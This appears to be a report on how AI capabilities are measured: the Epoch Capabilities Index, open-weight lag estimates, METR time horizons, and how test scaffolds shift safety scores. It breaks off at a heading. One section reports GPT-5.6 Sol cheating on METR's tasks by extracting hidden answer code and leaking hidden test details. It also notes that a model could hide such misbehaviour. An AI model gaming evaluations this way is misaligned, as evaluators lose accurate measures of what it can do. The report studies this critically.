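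"More capable" here means higher on this one scale, and the 99% depends on the assumption that one scale is adequate. Lee's earlier breakdown in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* scored Astra above Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but below it on software-engineering benchmarks (164 to 167). Someone choosing a model for programming would have had good reason to prefer Fable 5.1, even though it is almost certainly lower on the overall scale.

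Overall scores have changed since Lee's figures. By late October, Epoch AI listed Astra at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 166. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, which can change a model's score even when that model has no new results. Astra's score rose by three points from Lee's figure, or about two and a half months of progress, while its lead changed by one point. Differences between current scores are therefore safer to quote than a score from an old announcement.

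### Months behind as a unit

ECI points mean little to most readers, so people often convert them into time. Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. For cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave a lag of six to seven months in October. GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on a cyber version of the ECI, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April.

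This method finds the date when closed models reached a similar score. Unlike dividing a gap in points by a yearly rate, it needs only the order of the scores and the release dates, so a lag in months can be meaningful even if a gap in points is not.

The two methods can give different answers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months and 8 points since January. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. The group also compared the gap to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. Such differences arise partly because the frontier advances in jumps. Suppose a closed model scores 150 in January, another scores 158 in April, and an open-weight model scores 150 in May. The open-weight model is 8 points behind but lags by only four months, because it matches the best closed model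 from January.

The difference in capability represented by a one-month lag also varies over time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that the ECI was rising roughly two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among earlier ones, so a four-month lag now probably represents a larger difference than it did in 2023. If every developer stopped releasing models for six months, the lag would grow by six months even though no model had changed.

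Raschka's three months and Epoch AI's six to seven concern different models, dates and collections of tests, so they don't show that open-weight models are twice as far behind in cybersecurity as in general. Estimates of the cyber lag also vary between testers. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. A real difference between the cyber and general lags is plausible, but showing it would require measuring both for the same models on the same day.

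Policymakers usually want to know how long defenders have before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed one. A lag measures how long ago closed models reached the current open-weight level. It predicts how long defenders have only if open-weight developers keep up their pace, and one strong open-weight release could suddenly shorten it.

### Whether one number is enough

Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity, though they acknowledge that it can't fully capture a model's capabilities. It works fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation in results on average.

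Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested the assumption on different data, a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The snapshot covers 421 configurations (a configuration is a model at one effort setting) and twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls "economic", imitate paid professional work. The main tests use only the 96 configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks.

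Zhu's structural test used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden variables that could explain why scores rise and fall together. The first component accounted for as much variation as 9.5 of the twelve benchmarks. The second accounted for less than one benchmark's worth, which is less than random data would produce. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

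The predictive test held out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation. Three factors explained 81%, a small but statistically significant improvement. The predictive test therefore supports using several numbers, unlike the structural test, which supports using one.

The results are compatible because, with only 96 configurations, a second factor has to be fairly strong to stand out from chance, but even a weak one can improve predictions. The predictive result is less secure, because it holds for linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but reverses for methods based on decision trees. The three factors improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks at least as much on average, so whatever the single number misses isn't specific to paid work.

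Zhu also found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the dominant factor. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, which makes different abilities look more like one ability than they would among models released in the same month. Adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range includes no drop.

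Epoch AI has compared models' scores on the index with their performance on its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Each model got one attempt per task and about as much context as a new employee would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65%, although Astra was three points ahead on the index. In November, Epoch AI tested their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were roughly tied on the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the work tasks, though neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

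If the two rounds are comparable, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about five points higher than its predecessor on the index but no higher on the work tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark scores diverge from performance on real work because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and because developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks.

The 17-point gap is suggestive but not conclusive. If the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 9 points, so part of the gap could be luck. Epoch AI's research tasks also cover only one kind of work.

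### From general ability to a particular danger

Misjudging a specific capability from a general index matters more when the capability is dangerous than when it is drafting a research report to Epoch AI's standard. For Zhu's economic benchmarks, predictions from the average of the other benchmarks were typically wrong by 0.47 standard deviations. If a test of a dangerous capability follows general ability equally closely, and the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the difference between the errors for two models with the same average would have a standard deviation of about 0.67. About one such pair in seven would then differ by more than one standard deviation on the dangerous capability.

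Success on a single task can change abruptly with a small rise in the general index. GPT-6 Astra compromised AISI's Zero Energy network in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, although Lee's breakdown put Sol only four points lower on the index. For four points to raise the chance of success from 5% to 95%, the slope would have to be about 1.5, seven times ARC-AGI's. This doesn't contradict the index, because single tasks often have steeper curves than whole benchmarks. But AISI could have predicted from the index only that Astra was more likely to succeed than Sol, not that success would go from never to always.

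Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score even if it is very capable in its field, so a low ECI can't rule out danger from a model built for biology or hacking. A narrower index helps, but it has less data. Mantell and Stewart advise caution about some scores on the cyber version because those scores come from only a few tests. Even an excellent cyber index would measure only capability, not safeguards or propensity.

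A general index is more useful for deciding when to examine a model closely. The reference entry *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that Anthropic used its own version of the index to track the pace of progress when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under its safety policy. Dangerous abilities that depend on reasoning and programming will probably improve as general ability does. So when a model scores well above the trend, as Fable 5.2 did, its developer has good reason to repeat the specific tests that earlier models failed. A model that scores on or below the trend may still need those tests, particularly if its training focused on a dangerous field.

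## Human working time as a unit of capability

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. An hour of skilled work is easier to picture than a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for leading models such as OpenAI's o3, and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

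### From timed tasks to a horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and an automatic scorer. METR pays skilled professionals, with an average of about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 2.5.

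*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a typical task has about four human attempts. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's value instead.

AI agents get the same instructions and usually six attempts at each task. METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

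log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t).

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes. The left side, which uses the natural logarithm, is called the log-odds. The log-odds are 0 when p is 50% and increase with p. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. The 50% horizon is the t at which the log-odds are 0, so log₂(t) = α / β.

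Suppose an agent has a 60-minute horizon and β is 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than 60 minutes, so the log-odds of success are −1.2 and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of about 1.39. The task must therefore be 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter than 60 minutes, which makes the 80% horizon about 12 minutes. The success rate also falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the same agent should still complete about 8% of 16-hour tasks.

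METR (2026) gives a formula that calculates the horizon at any success rate from only the 50% horizon and the slope of the fitted curve, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. If an agent improves by solving a few very long tasks, the curve flattens and the agent's 80% horizon can fall. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, acknowledges this in a note for METR (2026) on common misreadings of the measure.

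### What the hours mean

Unlike general capability indices, human time has a true zero and a familiar unit. If one model has a horizon of two hours and another a horizon of one, the first can handle tasks that take people twice as long, at the same success rate. A policymaker can picture a two-hour programming task without knowing item response theory. Nguyen and Fithian call this approach "capability anchoring" and compare it with the Lexile Framework, which ties reading ability to the difficulty of texts.

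A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do any two-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its tasks with work for a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, and an experienced employee might do in 20 minutes what takes a newcomer two hours. Finally, a task only counts as long if it can't be split into short, independent tasks. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel.

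The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, and repeated runs on the same task usually have the same result. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs would solve 98% of such tasks at least once, but the agent solved only about two-thirds. Nguyen and Fithian see the same pattern across the suite. In 83% of cases, all of an AI's runs on a task had the same result, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Someone who wants to misuse a model therefore gains less from trying again than they would if runs were independent.

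A company that wants to delegate work may need high reliability, because some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't estimate a 99% horizon with its current methods. Kwa calculates that doing so would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, nearly all of them free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

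### How accurate the human times are

METR's formula treats each task's human time as exact, even if it rests on one or two successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating these times as uncertain, which widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

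The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves because an error by a constant factor cancels out. If METR's professionals all took twice as long as the best engineers, every horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. An error factor that grows with task length would not cancel. If METR estimated short tasks correctly but doubled the length of long ones, an old model's 10-minute horizon would be right, a new model's 10-hour horizon should be five hours, and METR would count one doubling too many between them.

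Errors of this kind are hard to rule out, because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that last eight hours or more. Another possible bias would arise if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

METR also fixes the success rate at 50%, regardless of how often people succeed. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead defines the horizon as the task length at which the AI's success rate falls to that of METR's human participants. For Claude Opus 4.5, this gives 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks, the horizon drops to 35.9 minutes. When the human and AI success curves run close together, a small shift in one moves their crossing point a long way, so METR was probably wise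 to choose a fixed percentage. The result also suggests that METR's participants often fail long tasks.

The published intervals are wide even without these problems. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. The intervals widen as models improve because the suite has few tasks left that they can't do.

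A small suite is also easier to train for. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the horizons of the best 2025 models fell, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A developer could raise its model's horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without intending to. One reply in the discussion was that the trend doesn't depend on those few tasks, because it shows six years of exponential growth and has been repeated on other datasets. This supports the trend but doesn't show that any particular model's measured horizon is accurate, which matters because risk decisions are usually about a particular model.

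### Equal multiples, unequal gains

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. Their baseline was a version of METR's formula that uses the same slope for every AI and predicts results better than the original.

They then replaced log₂(t) with f(log₂(t)), where f is a spline, a smooth curve that can rise steeply in one place and gently in another. They required only that f never decrease, so that longer tasks are at least as hard on average. A further model, based on item response theory, also gives each task its own difficulty. The spline sets the expected difficulty for a given task length, but individual tasks and groups of related tasks can be harder or easier than that. The model also accounts for the fact that repeated runs tend to have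 the same result.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for an AI than a 3-minute one. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

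For example, if an AI has a 2-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6, METR's formula implies that reaching a 30-minute horizon requires raising its success rate on 2-minute tasks from 50% to 91%. But if 30-minute tasks are harder than 2-minute tasks only by the amount that half a doubling of task length normally adds, raising that success rate to 57% would produce the same fifteenfold increase in horizon.

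Nguyen and Fithian checked that the new curves were not just fitting noise by dividing the tasks into five groups, keeping related tasks together, and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Both new curves beat the baseline on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For most individual AIs the improvement was within the margin of error, and for the strongest ones all the curves nearly coincide. The flat stretch therefore affects the picture of past AI progress more than the horizons of recent AIs.

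Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two diagnostic plots with any time horizon. One plots each task's estimated difficulty for AIs against its human time and draws the spline through the points. Longer tasks are not much harder where the spline is flat, and human time predicts difficulty poorly where the points scatter widely around it.

The other plot has a line for each of a few task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, showing how the chance of success has risen from one AI to the next. If the lines are well separated, human time predicts success. The lines for 4 and 15 minutes run close together, so an AI whose horizon rises from 4 to 15 minutes has barely improved at tasks of any length.

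Their analysis also gave each AI an ability score that was not converted into time. When they rescaled these scores to match METR's graph, the scores were almost identical to METR's time horizons (R² = 0.996), and matched them more closely than the corrected time horizons did. METR's graph may therefore be an excellent record of general ability on its suite, even where the hours on its axis are wrong. But an ability score has no natural unit, so reading the graph this way gives up the main attraction of time horizons.

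Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their models never use the AIs' release dates, so the method does not create the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also assume that METR's tasks represent real work, that one ability for the AI and one difficulty for the task describe each attempt well enough, and that human time means the same thing across tasks and METR measured it well. Critics question all three assumptions.

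Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used a similar model and found that exponential growth and three other patterns fit the data equally well but lead to very different forecasts. Horizons would pass 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 under exponential growth, but between mid-2028 and early 2032 under one accelerating pattern.

Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR doesn't model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's item-response model includes this variation, and its curves for the strongest AIs are nearly the same as the simple formula's. That makes a tenfold error unlikely for those AIs.

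### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Time Horizon 1.1 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others, its interim submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. Sol's time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs.

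| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Counting a cheating run as a failure is right if the model would have failed without cheating. If the model could have completed the task without cheating, the 11.3-hour figure is too low. Discarding the runs avoids this question but left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval exceeds five working years. Counting them as successes measures the ability to satisfy the scorer by any means. That ability could matter for security, since finding hidden code is a kind of hacking, but it is different from the ability to write the software.

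METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It also judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

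The conclusion is plausible, mainly because fully automated research is such a demanding standard that even a rough estimate can rule it out. But the evidence is weaker than a direct test would provide. A trend shows what to expect of a typical new model, but a safety evaluation should also detect an unusual model that is far above the trend. The other scores came from the developer, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report. METR states that this review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

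METR found the cheating reassuring in one respect. Sol misbehaved openly, and OpenAI had noticed and shared incidents from its own use of the model, so METR expects OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. This inference would fail for a model that had learned to hide its misbehaviour, and METR acknowledges that less visible misbehaviour in future models could be more concerning.

A later evaluation, METR's (2026) assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, relied less on horizons. Its main evidence came from a challenge to speed up the training of a small language model, a questionnaire, and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

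### Longer tasks and the same hour

By 2026 the tasks in the old suite were too short to measure the best models reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called for longer tasks, and in May METR added a notice to its graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported results on new, harder tasks. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10), compared with about 3.3-fold at the original rate of doubling every seven months.

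The new suite also includes work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans they tested on coding and optimization tasks. That makes the unit harder to extend, because measuring a horizon in human hours requires people who can finish the tasks.

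A horizon of an hour need not represent the same ability in both suites, because it depends on which hour-long tasks each suite contains. For example, in its previous change of suite, in January 2026, METR (2026) moved from its original 170 tasks to the 228 in Time Horizon 1.1, many of them carried over. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old suite and 59 times as long on the new one.

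Some of this was noise, and most of the new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals. But METR also thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty, so the new suite measures a slightly different quantity. With the new suite, the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models since 2023 and from 109 to 89 days for models since 2024. The choice of starting date therefore mattered more than the choice of suite. The 3.6 months reported in November, about 110 days, lie between the new suite's two figures.

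The old and new suites therefore share a unit only loosely, and dividing 27 hours by GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 does not show that horizons have grown 2.4-fold since June. To support that claim, METR would have to run the same models on both suites. If the two sets of horizons agreed, or differed by a constant factor, METR could join the series. It would also need to check that difficulty keeps rising steadily with human time, which Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume for tasks longer than those in the old suite.

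Forecasts depend heavily on that assumption. In January, Kwa still stood by a projection, based on the original trend, that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. If the horizon started at 27 hours and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours in nine or ten months.

It is unclear what a very long horizon would mean. Most projects that take people months involve working with others. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or without any help. METR's older tasks are self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a person, so the data can't show which interpretation is right.

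### Tidy tasks and other kinds of work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to the common use of METR's graph as a forecast for office work in general, noting that those who share the graph often imply that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and require no knowledge of an existing project.

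METR's own research supports the criticism. A study in METR's *Notes* examined code changes that recent AI agents wrote for a popular benchmark, and found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Kwa explains such gaps much as Epoch AI did for its own work tasks, by saying that developers can train models on anything a computer can score.

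Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. One extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for real work and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes.

Part of that difference comes from the extrapolation from the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives an 80% horizon about as long as the 50% horizon that METR measured two months later, although 80% horizons are normally several times shorter than 50% horizons. If METR's 80% horizon were a fifth of its 50% horizon, as in the 60-minute example, it would be about five and a half hours, still roughly 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. This comparison is rough, because the models and tasks differ and some requests in real work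 may be impossible for anyone. But a gap that large is hard to explain unless benchmark tasks really differ from everyday research.

METR's main reply is that the trend matters more than the level. If real work always reduced horizons by the same factor, the doubling time would not change, just as it would not if all the human times were too long by the same factor. Naam disputes this too, reporting that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months of data from one company are not enough to settle the question, but they are the right kind of evidence. Horizons that are too long for messy work mostly lead developers to choose overly cautious safeguards, but they are a bigger problem for anyone predicting when AI will automate research.

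Horizons also vary greatly between fields. METR found that they were similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen, partly because models interpret images poorly. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR replies that horizons also grow exponentially in other fields, but from different starting points. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons from overall success rates alone for fields with less detailed data. On METR's own suite, these estimates were within a factor of two of those from the full method, and usually within 25%.

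Human working time may not be a useful unit in some fields. METR found little relation between human time and AI success in tasks about understanding videos. OpenAI found that the price of freelance programming jobs, which should roughly reflect the hours they take, did not predict whether a model could do them, and Kwa doesn't know why. Where longer tasks are not harder for an AI, the success curve is flat and the point where it crosses 50% is close to arbitrary. Testers who want to measure in human hours how much an AI helps with biological weapons or manipulation would first have to show that tasks in those fields that take people longer are also harder for AIs.

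## How the test setup changes the score

A score depends on the test setup, whether its unit is hours, index points or percentages. The setup is everything besides the model that affects the score, including the prompt, answer format, scaffold, tools and budget. For example, a model might solve 30 of 100 puzzles with a scaffold that erases its notes after every move, and 90 of the same puzzles with one that keeps them. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, are identical in both runs. The model has no single true score, much as a car has no single fuel consumption for both city streets and motorways, so which score to use depends on what the tester wants to know.

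### Peak, deployed and average performance

Peak performance is the best score a model can reach when testers try hard to bring out its abilities, a process called elicitation. They may rewrite prompts, add tools, raise the budget, retrain the model or switch off its safeguards. The peak indicates what a skilled and determined user could do with the model, so it is the right score to compare with capability thresholds. Outside testers often need the developer's help to get near it. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of the model and a guide to setting up Codex, its coding scaffold. Even with such help, testers can never be sure they have found the best setup, so a measured peak is a lower bound on the true peak.

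Deployed performance is what the model does in an actual product, with the product's usual prompts and effort setting. It indicates how often ordinary users will encounter bad behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one way to estimate it before release, which is to have the new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. Using this method, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. When OpenAI tried the method on a model already in use, half the estimates were within a factor of about 1.2 of the real rates. The system card also reports error rates on deliberately difficult prompts, which it warns do not represent average use.

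Average performance is the expected score across all plausible setups. A regulator might want it when comparing two models that thousands of companies will build into their own products, since nobody can test every product. But somebody has to decide which setups are plausible and how common each one is.

These targets can rank models differently. Suppose model A scores 90, 30 and 30 in three equally common scaffolds, and model B scores 60 in all of them. A has the higher peak (90 to 60), but B has the higher average (60 to 50). On a test where a high score means safe behaviour, the worst case is the lowest score across setups rather than the highest.

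Choosing the setup with the highest score also favours lucky results. If ten setups all have a true success rate of 50%, and chance adds an error of about 5 points to each result, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until a company's number improves. Testers can avoid the bias by choosing the setup on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another. A slightly inflated score is tolerable in a test for dangerous capabilities, where it errs on the side of caution, but not in a test of good behaviour.

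### The same questions in four scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much scaffolds change safety scores. The study tested six models from February 2026 on four benchmarks and scored 60,112 responses. The benchmarks were BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), a set of questions about sycophancy (here, agreeing with the user's opinions), and a mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench (refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones).

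Each model answered the questions both directly and in three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model could reason in steps and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first copy could revise it. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split each question into smaller ones, answered those separately, and combined the results.

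The share of safe answers was 75.9% without a scaffold, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences of less than 2 points as negligible, and the differences for ReAct and the critic were within that limit. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

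Much of this fall probably comes from the way map-reduce handles multiple-choice questions. Take the BBQ item that asks whether Maria or John is strong, where the correct answer is that the text doesn't say. The model might turn this into a smaller question, such as "What does the text suggest about each person's strength?" The copy of the model that answers it, called a worker, receives neither the original question nor the option "cannot be determined". A final call receives the original question and its options along with the workers' answers, which may already identify John as the strong one. When Gringras logged 150 map-reduce runs, 75 of the original questions contained answer options, but in any worker position, at most five workers received them.

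Gringras then added the answer options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the models, but none of it for Llama 4. Losing the options is therefore a good explanation for much of the fall, but not all.

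This makes the 7.3 points hard to apply to real products. A company that puts multiple-choice questions through this scaffold should expect worse answers. But most users don't ask multiple-choice questions, and the refusal test was the only open-ended benchmark the study ran through this scaffold.

The effect also differs widely between benchmarks, which the pooled figure doesn't show. Map-reduce lowered the TruthfulQA score by 19.3 points but raised the refusal score by 8.4. The refusal score can rise even when a model refuses fewer harmful prompts, because 375 of the 500 prompts in the test are harmless. A model that never refused anything would score 75%, about the same as the 74.5% the models scored without a scaffold. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless prompts, but Llama 4 refused 83.2% of harmful ones, down from 94.4%.

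The models differed most on sycophancy. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each model resisted the user's opinion. Gemini 3 Pro is missing because an older Gemini model answered its questions by mistake.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 | 44.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 | 43.9 |
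| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 | 35.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 | 31.9 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 | 16.8 |

Map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average across models rose by only 0.4 points, so a company could learn almost nothing from that average about the model it was using. Whether Opus or GPT-5.2 is less sycophantic depends on which score is compared. Opus is ahead by 6.5 points when asked directly and by less than a point on average, but GPT-5.2 has the better worst case (41.6 to 32.2).

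The scores may have moved in opposite directions because the smaller questions often repeated details about the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus included such details in about half of its cases and Llama 4 in about a quarter, and both models were more sycophantic in those cases. This is only a correlation, and Gringras found it after the fact.

A scaffold's internal prompts can affect the score more than its structure, and a label such as "multi-agent" or "map-reduce" covers both. In one experiment, each model reviewed its answers in chains of four calls, under instructions ranging from mild to aggressive. Mild instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 points for Mistral, mostly because the models began to answer "cannot be determined" even when the text contained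 the answer.

### Multiple choice and open questions

Gringras also gave five models the same 220 questions with and without answer options. Half the runs were direct and half used a scaffold in which every worker saw the whole question.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
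| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Removing the options made the models look safer on all three safety benchmarks, by about 5 to 20 points, and less knowledgeable on MMLU. It also changed which model came first on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 led Opus 57.1% to 42.1% with the options, but Opus led 75.0% to 60.0% without them.

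These differences don't isolate the effect of the format, because Gringras used a program to compare multiple-choice answers with a key but an AI judge to grade open-ended ones. If the judge was lenient, it would have created part of the gap. The lack of a clear difference on facts about AI is weak evidence against leniency, since that test had only ten questions and the judge used a separate rubric for each benchmark. Blinded human grading of the open-ended answers would be a better check. Until then, the 5 to 20 points are best read as the combined effect of changing the format and the scorer, which testers usually have to change together.

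Mistakes in the setup can also change the score. In a side test of commercial scaffolds, the models never chose BBQ's "unknown" option, which looked like severe bias. Gringras read the prompts and found that a loading error had left out the answer options.

Another limit is that Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, though map-reduce still lowered the score by 5.6 points when Opus was left out. The study also avoided dangerous capabilities, so it can't show whether scores for hacking or biology are as sensitive to the test setup, but it gives testers in those fields good reason to check.

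### How far a score generalizes

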